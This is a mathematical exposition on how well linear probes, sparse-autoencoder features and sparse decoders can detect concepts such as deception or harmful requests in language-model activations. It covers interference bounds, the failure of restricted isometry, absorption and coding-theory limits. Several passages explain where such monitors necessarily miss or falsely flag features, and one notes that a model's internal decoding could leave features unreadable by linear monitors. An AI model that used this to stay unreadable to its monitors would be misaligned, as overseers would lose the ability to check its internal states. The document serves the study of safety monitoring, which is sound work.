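When the coherence is low enough, the random-input guarantee allows k to grow in proportion to d/log m, eventually much faster than √d. But 4,096 dimensions are too few to benefit from this faster growth. With ε = 1% and the near-optimal coherence, the formula allows only 16 active features, half as many as the guarantee for *every* input. With a coherence of 0.11, the bracket is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. For one million features with a coherence near 1/√d, the random-input guarantee exceeds the guarantee for every input only above about 10,000 dimensions.

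These constants come from the proof and are conservative. By the Gaussian formula, all one million matched filters would be correct on 99% of random inputs with about 32 active features.

### Why linear monitors need about k² dimensions

A probe need not point in the direction of its feature, so a bound on the overlaps between features doesn't determine what linear monitors can do. Garg and colleagues therefore allow any probe vectors b₁, …, bₘ, but require every reading ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ to be within ε of the true strength xᵢ on every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that the number of dimensions needed is at most of order k² log m and at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

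The upper bound uses matched filters and random directions whose coordinates are all ±1/√d. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that some dictionary has every overlap below μ if d is larger than 4 ln m/μ². Setting μ = ε/k keeps the interference from any k features below ε and gives

d ≈ 4k² ln m/ε²

With 50 of one million features active and a tolerance of 0.5, this is about 550,000 dimensions. The structured construction above needs only 16,384, the next power of 4. At that size its coherence is 1/128, so 50 features interfere by at most 0.39. The Welch bound rules out this method below about 9,900 dimensions.

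A lower bound is harder to prove, because features can overlap heavily and still be easy to read. Garg and colleagues give an example in which they add the same large vector to every feature direction. All the features then point in nearly the same direction, so the coherence is close to 1. But probes that are almost perpendicular to the shared vector hardly respond to it, and their readings remain accurate. Each probe's inner product with the *other* features is what has to be small. As Shi and colleagues point out, the Welch bound by itself only shows the limits of the kμ argument, and a different choice of probes might have avoided those limits.

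The proof that no choice escapes starts by supposing that d is too small and then constructs an input on which some probe fails.

1. Form the m × m matrix with entries ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. Its rank is at most d. Its diagonal entries are within ε of 1, because each probe must read its own feature correctly when nothing else is active.
2. A lemma by the mathematician Noga Alon states that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If the other n² − n entries of an n × n matrix are below η in absolute value, the rank is at least of order log n/(η² log(1/η)), for η between 1/√n and 1/2. Since d is too small for η of about ε/k, some entry off the diagonal must exceed ε/k.
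3. One large entry is not enough for a contradiction, so Garg and colleagues apply the lemma to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. Each such group must contain a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/k.
4. Now draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains a line. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, implies that the graph then has at least 2km lines.
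5. With 2km interfering pairs and m probes, at least one probe has 2k or more interfering features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign.
6. Activate those k features together. Each shifts the reading by more than ε/k in the same direction, so the total error exceeds ε.

The proof requires the number of features, m, to be larger than 5k³/ε², where k is the number of active features and ε is the tolerance. With one million features and a tolerance of 0.5, it covers up to 36 active features. The proof doesn't specify its constants, so it shows how the required number of dimensions grows but not how many dimensions a particular model needs.

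Garg and colleagues show that deciding whether a feature is present, which is all a monitor has to do, is not much easier than estimating its strength. Suppose all strengths are 0 or 1, and each probe has its own threshold and is scaled to read 1 when only its own feature is active. The threshold must then be below 1. The same argument produces k features that each interfere by more than 1/k with the same sign. If the sign is positive, their combined reading exceeds 1, and the monitor raises a false alarm. The published proof includes only this case. If the sign is negative, raising the interference cut-off from 1/k to 1/(k − 1) gives a miss, because k − 1 of the features then cancel the signal completely.

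Adding a bias to the reading only moves the threshold. An increasing activation function, such as those neural networks apply to each neuron, changes the scale of the readings but not their order. If such a monitor classified every input correctly, every reading with the feature present would be higher than every reading without it, so an ordinary threshold would work too. The lower bound therefore applies to these monitors, but not to ones that combine many readings nonlinearly.

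### Imperfect readings and correct decisions

Borobia and colleagues separate the two criteria in a paper that first appeared as *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery for Computation in Superposition*. Their minimum for the average squared interference of linear monitors, given earlier, is the square of the Welch bound. This minimum applies only if each probe reads its own feature at full strength. Otherwise, shrinking the probes could make the interference arbitrarily small, but it would also shrink the signal.

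This minimum applies to interference, which causes a mistake only when it moves a reading across the threshold. Borobia and colleagues consider d² random features, of which k are active at random. The readings of any linear probes have a root-mean-square error at least of order √(k/d). Yet for k up to a constant times d/log d, matched filters with a threshold of 0.5 identify every active feature correctly, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows.

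The paper also tests whether trained models come close to the minimum. It analyses 40 released dictionaries from five model families, 24 from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to express activations as sums of a few learned directions) and 16 from the weights of a language model. Even with the best linear probes, the average squared interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum, compared with at most 0.05% for random directions. An excess of 20% has the same effect on a monitor as 20% more active features. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, this excess would raise the false alarm rate from about 0.07% to 0.17%.

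The excess seems to reflect what the models have learned. For one small language model, the researchers compared autoencoders trained on the model with ones trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy. The copy's dictionaries were only 0.4% to 0.65% above the minimum, and they were closer to it than the trained model's dictionaries in all ten layers. However, a sparse autoencoder only estimates a model's features, and some of its directions may never be active.

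In small networks, the training objective made a far larger difference. Borobia and colleagues trained networks with 50 to 400 dimensions to compute simple functions of sparse features. Networks trained to minimise the fourth power of the error came within 0.1% of the minimum interference. Networks trained to minimise the squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum, and no linear monitor could classify their worst feature correctly on every input once two features could be active together. The direction vectors in these networks had very unequal lengths, and interference could easily exceed the signal from the short ones.

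### Whether one particular monitor must suffer

The bounds so far show that some features in a dictionary must overlap and that some probe must fail on some input. An operator with a single monitor needs to know whether the monitored feature and its probe are among them. That depends on how the dictionary divides its d dimensions among the features.

As before, let Σ be the sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ over all features. Define feature i's share as

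hᵢ = aᵢᵀΣ⁻¹aᵢ

(The subscript distinguishes it from the activation h.) Each share lies between 0 and 1. The shares add up to the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is the d × d identity matrix, so

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ = d

Borobia and colleagues show that hᵢ determines how well a linear probe can suppress interference. Among all probes that read feature i at full strength, the smallest possible sum of squared inner products with the other features is 1/hᵢ − 1. The probe Σ⁻¹aᵢ/hᵢ achieves it.

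The step from shares to error rates is derived here and does not come from a published source. Suppose that the strengths of the features vary independently with the same variance v and that there is no noise. The smallest possible variance of the interference is then v(1/hᵢ − 1). The monitored feature shifts the reading by 1 when it is present at full strength, so the best linear probe has a separation of

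Dᵢ² = hᵢ/(v(1 − hᵢ))

If each feature is active at strength 1 on a fraction k/m of inputs, v is about k/m. If every feature has an equal share, d/m, the formula gives D² = d/(k(1 − d/m)), which agrees with the earlier result for random directions. The table uses one million features in 4,096 dimensions, with 100 active on average. The threshold is halfway between the two mean readings.

| Share hᵢ (in dimensions) | Separation D | False alarm rate per reading |
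|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 4.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.0041 (the average) | 6.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 4 million |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 |

A monitor can therefore avoid all interference if hᵢ is 1, because its feature then has a dimension to itself. The other features share the remaining d − 1 dimensions, which raises their false alarm rate only from about 671 to 672 per million. Most of this benefit takes far less than a whole dimension. Raising the shares of 1,000 features from the average to 0.01 would take about 6 dimensions in total. Giving each of them a full dimension would take a quarter of all dimensions and raise the false alarm rate for all other features to about 2,700 per million.

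The shares still add up to d when the features have different variances. If feature j has variance vⱼ, Σ becomes the sum of the matrices vⱼaⱼaⱼᵀ, the i-th share is multiplied by vᵢ, and the formula for Dᵢ holds with vᵢ in place of v. For a given separation, a rare feature uses less of this budget than a common one because its variance is smaller. With noise, the features' shares add up to less than d.

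Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proposed a closely related quantity, the capacity of a feature. For unit-length directions it is

Cᵢ = 1/(⟨aᵢ, a₁⟩² + ⟨aᵢ, a₂⟩² + … + ⟨aᵢ, aₘ⟩²)

Capacities lie between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most d. The interference of a matched filter has variance v(1/Cᵢ − 1), so the formula above gives the filter's separation if Cᵢ replaces hᵢ. Capacity is therefore the part of the share that a matched filter can use. It never exceeds hᵢ, because no matched filter can do better than the best linear probe.

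In a tight frame, each feature's share equals its capacity. Σ is then m/d times the identity matrix, so the best linear probe is a rescaled matched filter and has the same ROC curve. In the pentagon, each feature has a share and a capacity of 2/5. Adding a sixth feature perpendicular to the plane would give that feature a share of 1 and leave the others at 2/5, for a total of 3. If the sixth feature were in the plane instead, the six shares would total only 2.

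A model may not give much capacity to the features an operator wants to monitor. In the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, training divides capacity according to how much each feature matters to the training objective. The most important features get a full dimension, the least important get none, and those in between may share dimensions if they are sparse enough. A feature for deception or misuse would get a lot of capacity only if representing it clearly helped the model with its training task.

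A large share also doesn't guarantee few errors, since it limits only the variance of the interference. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with 2d features in which every direction occurs twice. All the shares are 1/2 and the average squared interference is as small as possible, but no monitor can distinguish a feature from its twin. If each feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, the formula gives a separation of about 32, at which a normal distribution would produce essentially no errors. But the monitor raises a false alarm whenever the twin is active without the monitored feature, which happens on about 0.1% of inputs. The normal approximation fails because all the interference comes from one large overlap rather than many small ones.

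Shares do set a limit on worst-case performance. A feature with a small share is easy to imitate, because a combination of other features with small coefficients can reproduce its direction. As with the pair inside the quadrilateral in the pentagon, an average of activations with the feature can then coincide with an average of activations without it, and no linear probe can classify all of them correctly. Borobia and colleagues prove that for hᵢ up to 1/2 this happens, at the latest, once the number of active features can reach

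1 + √((m − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ))

In any dictionary, at least one feature has a share no larger than the average, d/m, and at that average this expression equals 1 plus the reciprocal of the Welch bound. Any dictionary of one million features in 4,096 dimensions therefore contains a feature that no linear monitor can detect correctly on every input with up to 66 active features. The near-optimal dictionary guarantees correct detection of every feature with up to 32 active features, so it is within about a factor of two of the best possible. By the same theorem, each of the 40 trained dictionaries has a feature for which detection must fail at some number of active features. That number ranges from 13 to 45 across the dictionaries, 4 to 40 fewer than for random dictionaries of the same sizes.

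A monitor can need a much larger share to be right on every combination of features than to perform well on typical inputs. With 1,000 active features out of one million, a share of 0.04 is enough for a separation of 6.4 on typical inputs, but a linear monitor needs a share of at least about 0.5 to be right on every input with that many active features.

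## Restricted isometry and monitors that decode before they judge

Linear monitors need about k² dimensions to be right on every input with k active features. Compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse vectors from a small number of measurements, needs only about k log(m/k). It needs fewer because it estimates all the active features jointly, while a linear probe reads each feature on its own. A monitor could also estimate the features jointly and apply its threshold only after removing the interference.

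### The restricted isometry constant

Let A be the d × m matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Without noise, the activation is h = Ax, where x lists the strengths of all m features. As defined in *Applications of Compressed Sensing in Communications Networks* (2013), the restricted isometry constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most s non-zero entries. If δₛ is 0, A preserves the length of all these vectors exactly.

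For unit-length directions, δ₂ equals the coherence μ. Larger values of s cover larger groups of features, for which δₛ can be much higher than δ₂. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have a δ₂ of 0.5. But they add up to zero, so δ₃ is 1, and the activation when all three features are active at equal strength is the same as when none are. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that spreading directions out as far as possible is not enough.

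A small δₛ also keeps groups of features nearly perpendicular to one another. Let x and y be two lists of strengths, each of length 1, with no active feature in common and at most s active features in total. Then x + y and x − y both have a squared length of 2, so

‖A(x + y)‖² ≤ 2(1 + δₛ) and ‖A(x − y)‖² ≥ 2(1 − δₛ)

The left-hand sides differ by 4⟨Ax, Ay⟩, which is therefore at most 4δₛ. Replacing y with −y gives the same bound for −4⟨Ax, Ay⟩, so |⟨Ax, Ay⟩| ≤ δₛ. *CoSaMP* (2008), a paper on a decoding algorithm, includes a general version of this result.

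For a matched filter, let x be feature 1 alone, so that Ax = a₁, and let y be the strengths of the k interfering features, rescaled to length 1. Undoing the rescaling gives

|interference| ≤ δₖ₊₁ · L

where L is again the length of the vector of interfering strengths. If all the strengths are 1, L is √k.

### The width needed for a linear read

A matched filter with a threshold of 0.5 therefore makes no errors if δₖ₊₁ is at most 0.5/√k. With k = 50 active features, the limit is 0.071. The limit gets stricter as k grows, which is why a linear read needs so many dimensions.

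For a matrix with independent normal entries of variance 1/d, δₛ is at most of order √(s log(m/s)/d) with high probability. This follows from a standard bound for one fixed set of s features, added up over all such sets. Setting δₖ₊₁ equal to ε/√k, where ε is the tolerated interference, gives a width of order

d ~ k² log(m/k)/ε²

The required dimension grows with k at the same rate as in the coherence argument, but the constants are larger. With 50 of one million features active and a tolerance of 0.5, this route requires about 1.4 million dimensions, compared with about 550,000 for the coherence argument. Restricted isometry controls every combination of features, which is more than a matched filter requires.

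Li and colleagues find that k² log m is also the right order for their units that test whether two features are both present. This result holds if an adversary picks the active features after seeing a random dictionary and log k is small compared with log m.

### Why joint decoding needs fewer dimensions

If two different lists of strengths each have at most k active features, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, A cannot map this difference to zero, so the two lists produce different activations. The activation therefore determines which features are active and how strong each one is. The threshold of 1 stays the same as k grows, whereas the condition for a matched filter becomes stricter.

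Extracting the information takes a decoder that solves for all the features together. The best-known method, ℓ₁ minimisation, takes all lists of strengths x that satisfy Ax = h and selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Weed (2017), in *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard*, summarises when this works. Emmanuel Candès showed that the method recovers every list with k active features exactly if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Cai and Zhang later raised the limit to 1/√2, or about 0.707. Vompa notes that the recovery remains stable if the activation contains limited noise.

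With one million features and 50 active, the bound for normal matrices guarantees a δ₁₀₀ below 0.707 in about 32,000 dimensions. This guarantee covers every possible input. The same kind of bound requires far more dimensions for a linear read, 1.4 million.

The k log(m/k) result does not guarantee that a linear probe will have few errors in the worst case. If δ₅₁ is 0.707, the bound above allows interference as large as 0.707 × √50 = 5, ten times the threshold. Choosing better probe vectors would not solve this problem, because the k² lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies to all linear probes.

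Joint decoding also requires a minimum width. Four directions in a plane are always linearly dependent, so the pentagon has a δ₄ of at least 1, and the guarantee fails for two active features. When features 2 and 5 are both active at strength 1, ℓ₁ minimisation returns feature 1 alone at strength 0.618, because 0.618 is less than the pair's total strength of 2. If negative strengths are not allowed, a monitor that decodes this way and applies a threshold of 0.5 makes the same three mistakes on the ten pairs as the matched filter.

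### Checking whether a dictionary qualifies

Several simple random methods produce matrices with the restricted isometry property with high probability, but checking whether a given matrix has the property is hard. For 50 active features out of one million, δ₁₀₀ covers about 10⁴⁴² sets of features.

Weed proved that no efficient algorithm can check every matrix for the restricted isometry property, even approximately, unless P = NP. For any δ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish matrices that have the property for k and δ from those that fail a weaker version, in which k is smaller and δ larger by certain constant factors. This is a worst-case result, so the dictionaries of language models may or may not be among the hard cases.

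Coherence gives an easily computed bound on δₛ, which is at most (s − 1)μ for unit-length directions. In the near-optimal dictionary of one million features in 4,096 dimensions, where μ is 1/64, this bound certifies ℓ₁ minimisation for up to 23 active features. Matched filters are guaranteed to work for up to 32 in the same dictionary, so the bound doesn't show any benefit from joint decoding.

δₛ is also at least μ whenever s is 2 or more, so a single pair of near-duplicate directions is enough to break the property. If two directions have an overlap of 0.95, strengths of 1 and −1 almost cancel, and δ₂ is at least 0.95. Trained models probably contain such pairs, because related concepts can have similar directions.

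A monitor can still work well in a dictionary that fails the restricted isometry test, because the property covers all features at once, and confusing two near-duplicates is harmless if the monitor is meant to detect a different feature. The problem is serious if the monitored feature has a near-duplicate. With an overlap of 0.95 and unit strengths, the two features' activations are only 0.32 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular features. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, even the best possible test between these two activations is wrong about 6% of the time.

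### Decoders on typical inputs

On random inputs, joint decoding has a much smaller advantage. Li and colleagues calculate the width at which one-step thresholding reads all m features correctly with high probability. With the best common threshold, it is

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

The first root reflects the lowest reading among the k active features, and the second reflects the highest among the m − k inactive ones. For comparison, the Lasso is known to identify the active features in about 2k ln(m − k) dimensions. It minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute strengths.

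| Active features, out of one million | One step, threshold 0.5 | One step, best threshold | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,530 | 3,240 | 1,380 |
| 100 | 11,050 | 6,870 | 2,760 |

The best threshold for 50 active features is about 0.65. It is above the midpoint because the inactive features that could cause a false alarm far outnumber the active ones that could cause a miss.

All these widths are asymptotic and assume a random Gaussian dictionary and a decoder that has an exact copy of it. At realistic sizes, the transition from failure to success is gradual. By the Gaussian formula, about one random input in five would still have at least one wrong reading at the width of 3,240.

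The Lasso needs less than half as many dimensions as the best one-step threshold in these examples. According to the formulas, the threshold never needs more than 4 times as many dimensions as the Lasso, and the ratio approaches 1 as m becomes extremely large compared with k. Joint decoding helps much more in the worst case, where it reduces the growth in required dimensions from about k² to k.

For a single monitor, the benefit is smaller still. In 4,096 dimensions with one million features, by the formulas, one-step thresholding can recover about 62 active features and the Lasso about 148. At 148 active features, a single matched filter with a threshold of 0.5 has a false alarm rate of about 0.4% per reading, which is roughly the highest rate from random interference that the Lasso could eliminate by recovering every feature. If the matched filter's rate is higher, too many features are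 active for full recovery, although a joint decoder might still improve the estimate for the monitored feature.

### One round of correction

Iterative hard thresholding is a simple joint decoder. It starts with the ordinary matched-filter readings and repeatedly corrects them:

1. Keep the k largest readings as estimates of the strengths, and set the rest to zero.
2. Compute the activation that these estimates would produce, and subtract it from the real one. The difference is the residual.
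3. Read every feature from the residual, add these readings to the estimates, and return to step 1.

Suppose three features in a large dictionary matter for an input. Feature 2 has an overlap of 0.3 with feature 1 and −0.3 with feature 3, while features 1 and 3 are perpendicular. Feature 1, the monitored feature, is absent, feature 2 is active at strength 3, and feature 3 is active at strength 1. The decoder keeps two features in each round.

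| Feature | True strength | First reading | First estimate | Reading from residual | Sum | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.70 | 2.70 | −0.27 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the matched filters would raise a false alarm for feature 1 and miss feature 3, both because of the strong feature 2. One round of correction fixes both errors. Two more rounds bring the estimates for features 2 and 3 to 2.95 and 0.99.

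Every reading in this procedure is linear. The procedure is nonlinear because it discards the smaller readings, and that choice determines what the next round subtracts. The decoder also needs the directions of features 2 and 3, even if the operator only cares about feature 1.

### Why a standard sparse autoencoder keeps the linear limit

Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary from activations without labels, so they might seem to be the natural way to build such a decoder. But the standard design estimates the features in a single step. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, give the encoder as

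f(h) = σ(W h + b)

The matrix W has one row per learned feature, b is a list of offsets, and σ acts on each entry separately. In the JumpReLU version, σ keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero.

Each learned feature is therefore a linear probe with a threshold, and differs from an ordinary probe only in how its vector was found. At any false alarm rate, the best linear probe on the same layer detects at least as many harmful cases as a monitor that uses one of these features. In the TopK version, the encoder keeps the k largest readings, so the threshold varies between inputs, but the encoder still does not correct any reading for interference. A classifier that combines many learned features is not linear in the activation, so it can detect more harmful cases than the best linear probe at the same false alarm rate.

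Vompa's IHT-SAE adds iterative hard thresholding to a TopK autoencoder. The usual encoder makes the first estimate, and each later round corrects it with a learned step size. Vompa compared it with MP-SAE, an earlier design that starts from zero and adds one feature at a time, subtracting its contribution before choosing the next. Vompa tested them on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B. All the autoencoders could use 32 active features, and their dictionaries had four times as many features as the activation had dimensions.

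| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: increase in loss | Qwen3-4B: increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 rounds | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

The increase in loss measures how much worse the model performs when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation. IHT-SAE roughly halved this increase for CLIP. For Qwen3-4B, four rounds of IHT-SAE made no clear difference and 16 rounds made the increase larger, while MP-SAE reduced it by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely strong features in the language model's activations, which MP-SAE can remove before they distort the estimates of weaker ones.

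The extra rounds also reduce how much computation activation monitors save. Each round of IHT-SAE takes about as much computation as a whole TopK pass, and 32 rounds of MP-SAE take the same amount as 16 of IHT-SAE. The tests on the two models measured reconstruction, so they don't show whether either design would give a monitor fewer false alarms or misses.

A language model might do some of this decoding itself. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can implement iterative sparse decoders. If a model does this, its later layers could use features that no linear monitor can read reliably. A model could also compensate for interference in advance by adjusting the strengths it gives to features. In Vompa's simulations, one-step readings were more accurate with strengths optimised this way than with ordinary strengths.

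### Learned features compared with trained probes

Given labelled examples, ordinary probes usually do at least as well as sparse autoencoder features. Shi and colleagues review two broad comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested settings where autoencoder features might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed inputs. Probes on these features did better on some datasets, but in every setting they did worse on average than logistic regression on the baseline activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the detection of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Linear probes and simple differences between class averages were among the best methods, and autoencoder features did worse. However, the autoencoder used for the smaller model had been trained on a different version of that model.

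The same pattern appears for deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes on Gemma-2-27B's activations with probes on autoencoder features from one layer. The feature probes mostly scored the same or slightly lower. The main exception was a "harm-pressure" setting, where the autoencoder features improved some scores and seemed to help separate deception from other safety-related signals.

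Other results are more favourable to autoencoders. Mallagundla and Patel cite a Rakuten system for detecting personal data, in which probes trained on autoencoder features from synthetic data transferred to real traffic better than other probes did. They also trained small classifiers to label each token with one of seven business topics. Classifiers trained on raw activations matched those trained on autoencoder features only when they were several times larger, so the autoencoder features allowed a smaller monitor but did not raise the best achievable accuracy.

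The benefit is clearest when the operator has no examples of harmful text. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe data and flag whatever looks unusual. Switching one such detector from activations to autoencoder features raised its mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Even at 0.806, the detector would miss about 87% of harmful cases at a 1% false alarm rate, if scores for safe and harmful text were normally distributed with equal spread.

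Autoencoders can also suggest what to monitor. Shi and colleagues describe work at Anthropic that found learned features for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet. These were selected examples, and the work did not measure how reliably the features detect such content.

### Misses caused by absorption

A learned feature can also miss cases for a reason unrelated to overlapping directions. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a more general feature's role, and the general feature is then inactive whenever the specific one is active. Shi and colleagues explain the mechanism with two perpendicular directions.

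Suppose a₁ represents "harmful request" and a₂ represents "asks for malware", which occurs only with the first. The activation is then 0, a₁ or a₁ + a₂. The obvious autoencoder reads a₁ and a₂ separately, so a malware request activates two learned features. An alternative autoencoder reads the first feature with the vector a₁ − a₂ and uses a₁ + a₂ as the output direction of the second. On a malware request, the first reading is 1 − 1 = 0, and the second feature alone reconstructs the activation.

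Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly, but the alternative uses one active feature where the obvious version uses two. Training that penalises the sum of the feature activations therefore favours absorption. If a fifth of harmful requests ask for malware, a monitor based on the first learned feature misses at least 20% of harmful requests, although a linear probe along a₁ would catch them all. Adding the second feature to the monitor would fix the problem, but the operator would first have to find that feature.

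Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a learned feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", where a feature for that particular word was active instead. Removing the feature for "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other feature had little effect. Across many autoencoders, the mean absorption rate reached about 35%, and it rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. These rates come from a spelling task and depend on hand-set thresholds, so they do not estimate the miss rate for harmful text.

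Making the dictionary smaller can cause the opposite problem. An autoencoder with too few features tends to merge correlated ones, an effect called hedging. A monitor based on a feature that merges a harmful concept with a harmless one could raise false alarms when only the harmless one is present.

A learned feature may have nearly the right output direction and still never respond to the true feature. In a synthetic test by Bal (2026), 22 learned features each matched a true feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Two of them never activated when their true feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded autoencoder the number rose to as many as 17. A monitor that relied on such a feature would have a miss rate of 100%.

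## What coding theory says about the lowest possible error

Linear probes, autoencoder features and sparse decoders all use the same d numbers in the activation, and each may miss some of the information in them. Coding theory, the study of reliable communication through noise, gives lower limits on error that apply however a monitor processes the activation. It can be applied here by treating the set of active features as the message and the activation as the codeword.

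### How many directions fit

A spherical code is a set of unit vectors in which every pair is separated by at least a chosen angle. If only one feature were active at a time, the dictionary would be the code, and a decoder could identify the feature by finding the direction nearest to the noisy activation. The decoder could tolerate more noise if the angles between directions were wider.

A dictionary reaches the Welch bound only if all its overlaps have the same absolute size μ, and at most d(d + 1)/2 directions can have this property. The proof represents each direction aᵢ by the symmetric d × d matrix aᵢaᵢᵀ. The inner product of two such matrices is ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩², which is 1 for a matrix with itself and μ² for two different ones. Matrices with this pattern are linearly independent, and symmetric d × d matrices have only d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. For d = 4,096, the limit is about 8.4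 million directions.

The examples with one million features are below this limit, but a large model might exceed it. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) mentions a study that found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and described that count as probably orders of magnitude too low.

Above d(d + 1)/2 directions, the Levenshtein bound is stronger than the Welch bound:

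μ ≥ √((3m − d² − 2d)/((d + 2)(m − d)))

The Levenshtein bound uses the average fourth power of the overlaps as well as their average square. It equals the Welch bound at d(d + 1)/2 directions and is higher above that number. *Game of Sloanes* (2019) describes the same switch between bounds for complex vectors. For 100 million features in 4,096 dimensions, the Levenshtein bound is 0.026 and the Welch bound is 0.016. The kμ argument could then guarantee error-free matched filters for at most 19 active features, compared with 32 for one million features. The structured dictionary of 2,049 sets of perpendicular directions meets the Levenshtein bound when it includes all 8.4 million directions, so no dictionary of that size has a lower coherence.

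However large m becomes, the Levenshtein bound never rises above √(3/(d + 2)), or 0.027 here. The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound covers larger overlaps. With s = √(1 − μ²), the form in *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012) limits the number of directions, for large d, to about

ln m ≤ d · [((1 + s)/2s) ln((1 + s)/2s) − ((1 − s)/2s) ln((1 − s)/2s)]

If every overlap must be at most 0.1, at most around 10³¹ directions fit in 4,096 dimensions. A simple covering argument shows that at least 7 billion are possible. Each direction rules out two small caps of the sphere, one around itself and one around its opposite, and we can keep adding directions until the caps cover the sphere. *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2018) improves this kind of lower bound by a factor proportional to the number of dimensions, but the gap between the lower and upper bounds is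 still enormous.

For a fixed tolerated overlap, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with d. If the overlap has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d, the number grows only as a power of d (*Counting sheaves using spherical codes*, 2012). Either way, a shortage of directions is unlikely to limit a monitor. Telling apart *sets* of active features is harder, because there are far more sets than features.

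### The bits needed to answer questions about features

There are C(m, k) ≈ 10²³⁵ ways to choose k = 50 active features from m = one million, so specifying the set exactly takes log₂ C(m, k) = 782 bits. A store can be smaller if it is only used to test whether a given feature is active and some errors are allowed.

The standard example is the Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a stored set. It is an array of bits, initially all 0. Several hash functions assign each item a few random positions, and storing the item sets those positions to 1. To test an item, the filter checks its positions and reports it as stored if they are all 1. The filter never misses a stored item, but it gives a false positive for an absent item if the stored items have together set all of that item's positions to 1. Interference in an activation is similar because several active features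 together can look like one that is absent.

*Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) proves a lower bound on the size of any such store that never misses a present feature and has a false alarm rate of e, averaged over all absent features.

1. Each state of the store corresponds to a list of features for which the answer is yes.
2. For any active set, some state lists all k active features and at most e(m − k) others.
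3. A list of k + e(m − k) features contains only C(k + e(m − k), k) different sets of size k, so one state can serve no more sets than that.
4. The store therefore needs at least C(m, k)/C(k + e(m − k), k) states.

Taking logarithms gives a minimum of

log₂ C(m, k) − log₂ C(k + e(m − k), k) bits

which is close to k log₂(1/e) when m is very large. For 50 active features and a false alarm rate of 1%, the minimum is 332 bits. A Bloom filter needs 1.44 times as many, or 479. The approximation fails once the expected number of false alarms is no longer much larger than k. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 it gives 830 bits, more than it takes to name the set exactly, while the full formula gives about 750.

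Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, extend the bound to stores that also miss a fraction b of the active features. For very large m, the minimum per active feature is

(1 − b) log₂((1 − b)/e) + b log₂(b/(1 − e)) bits

With e at 1%, allowing 1% misses lowers the total for 50 features only from 332 to 325 bits, and allowing 10% misses lowers it to 276. Removing all misses takes a limited number of bits per active feature, while the number needed to remove all false alarms grows without limit as m grows, because there are more absent features to rule out.

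Training can bring a network close to this minimum. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise about 15,000 random strings, and the networks' scores used about 12% more bits than the minimum for the same losses. That experiment stored information about the strings in the network's weights, whereas a monitor reads an activation.

The bound applies to the average error over all m features. The error for a single feature can be much lower, because one reliable bit is enough to answer every question about it. The counting argument therefore does not rule out a model that represents deception without error, if it represents other features less accurately.

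### The bits that an activation can carry

Without noise, d real numbers can carry unlimited information. With Gaussian noise, they carry at most

(d/2) log₂(1 + SNR) bits

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the mean squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise. This maximum is the channel capacity, which is unrelated to the capacity of a feature discussed earlier. For k unit-strength features and noise with a mean squared length of v², SNR is about k/v².

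When the signal and noise have equal squared length, 4,096 dimensions can carry 2,048 bits, more than the 782 needed to identify which 50 of one million features are active. The capacity falls to 782 bits only when the noise has 3.3 times the squared length of the signal. At that noise level, a matched filter with a threshold of 0.5 has false alarm and miss rates of about 1.5%, although the capacity limit does not yet rule out perfect identification.

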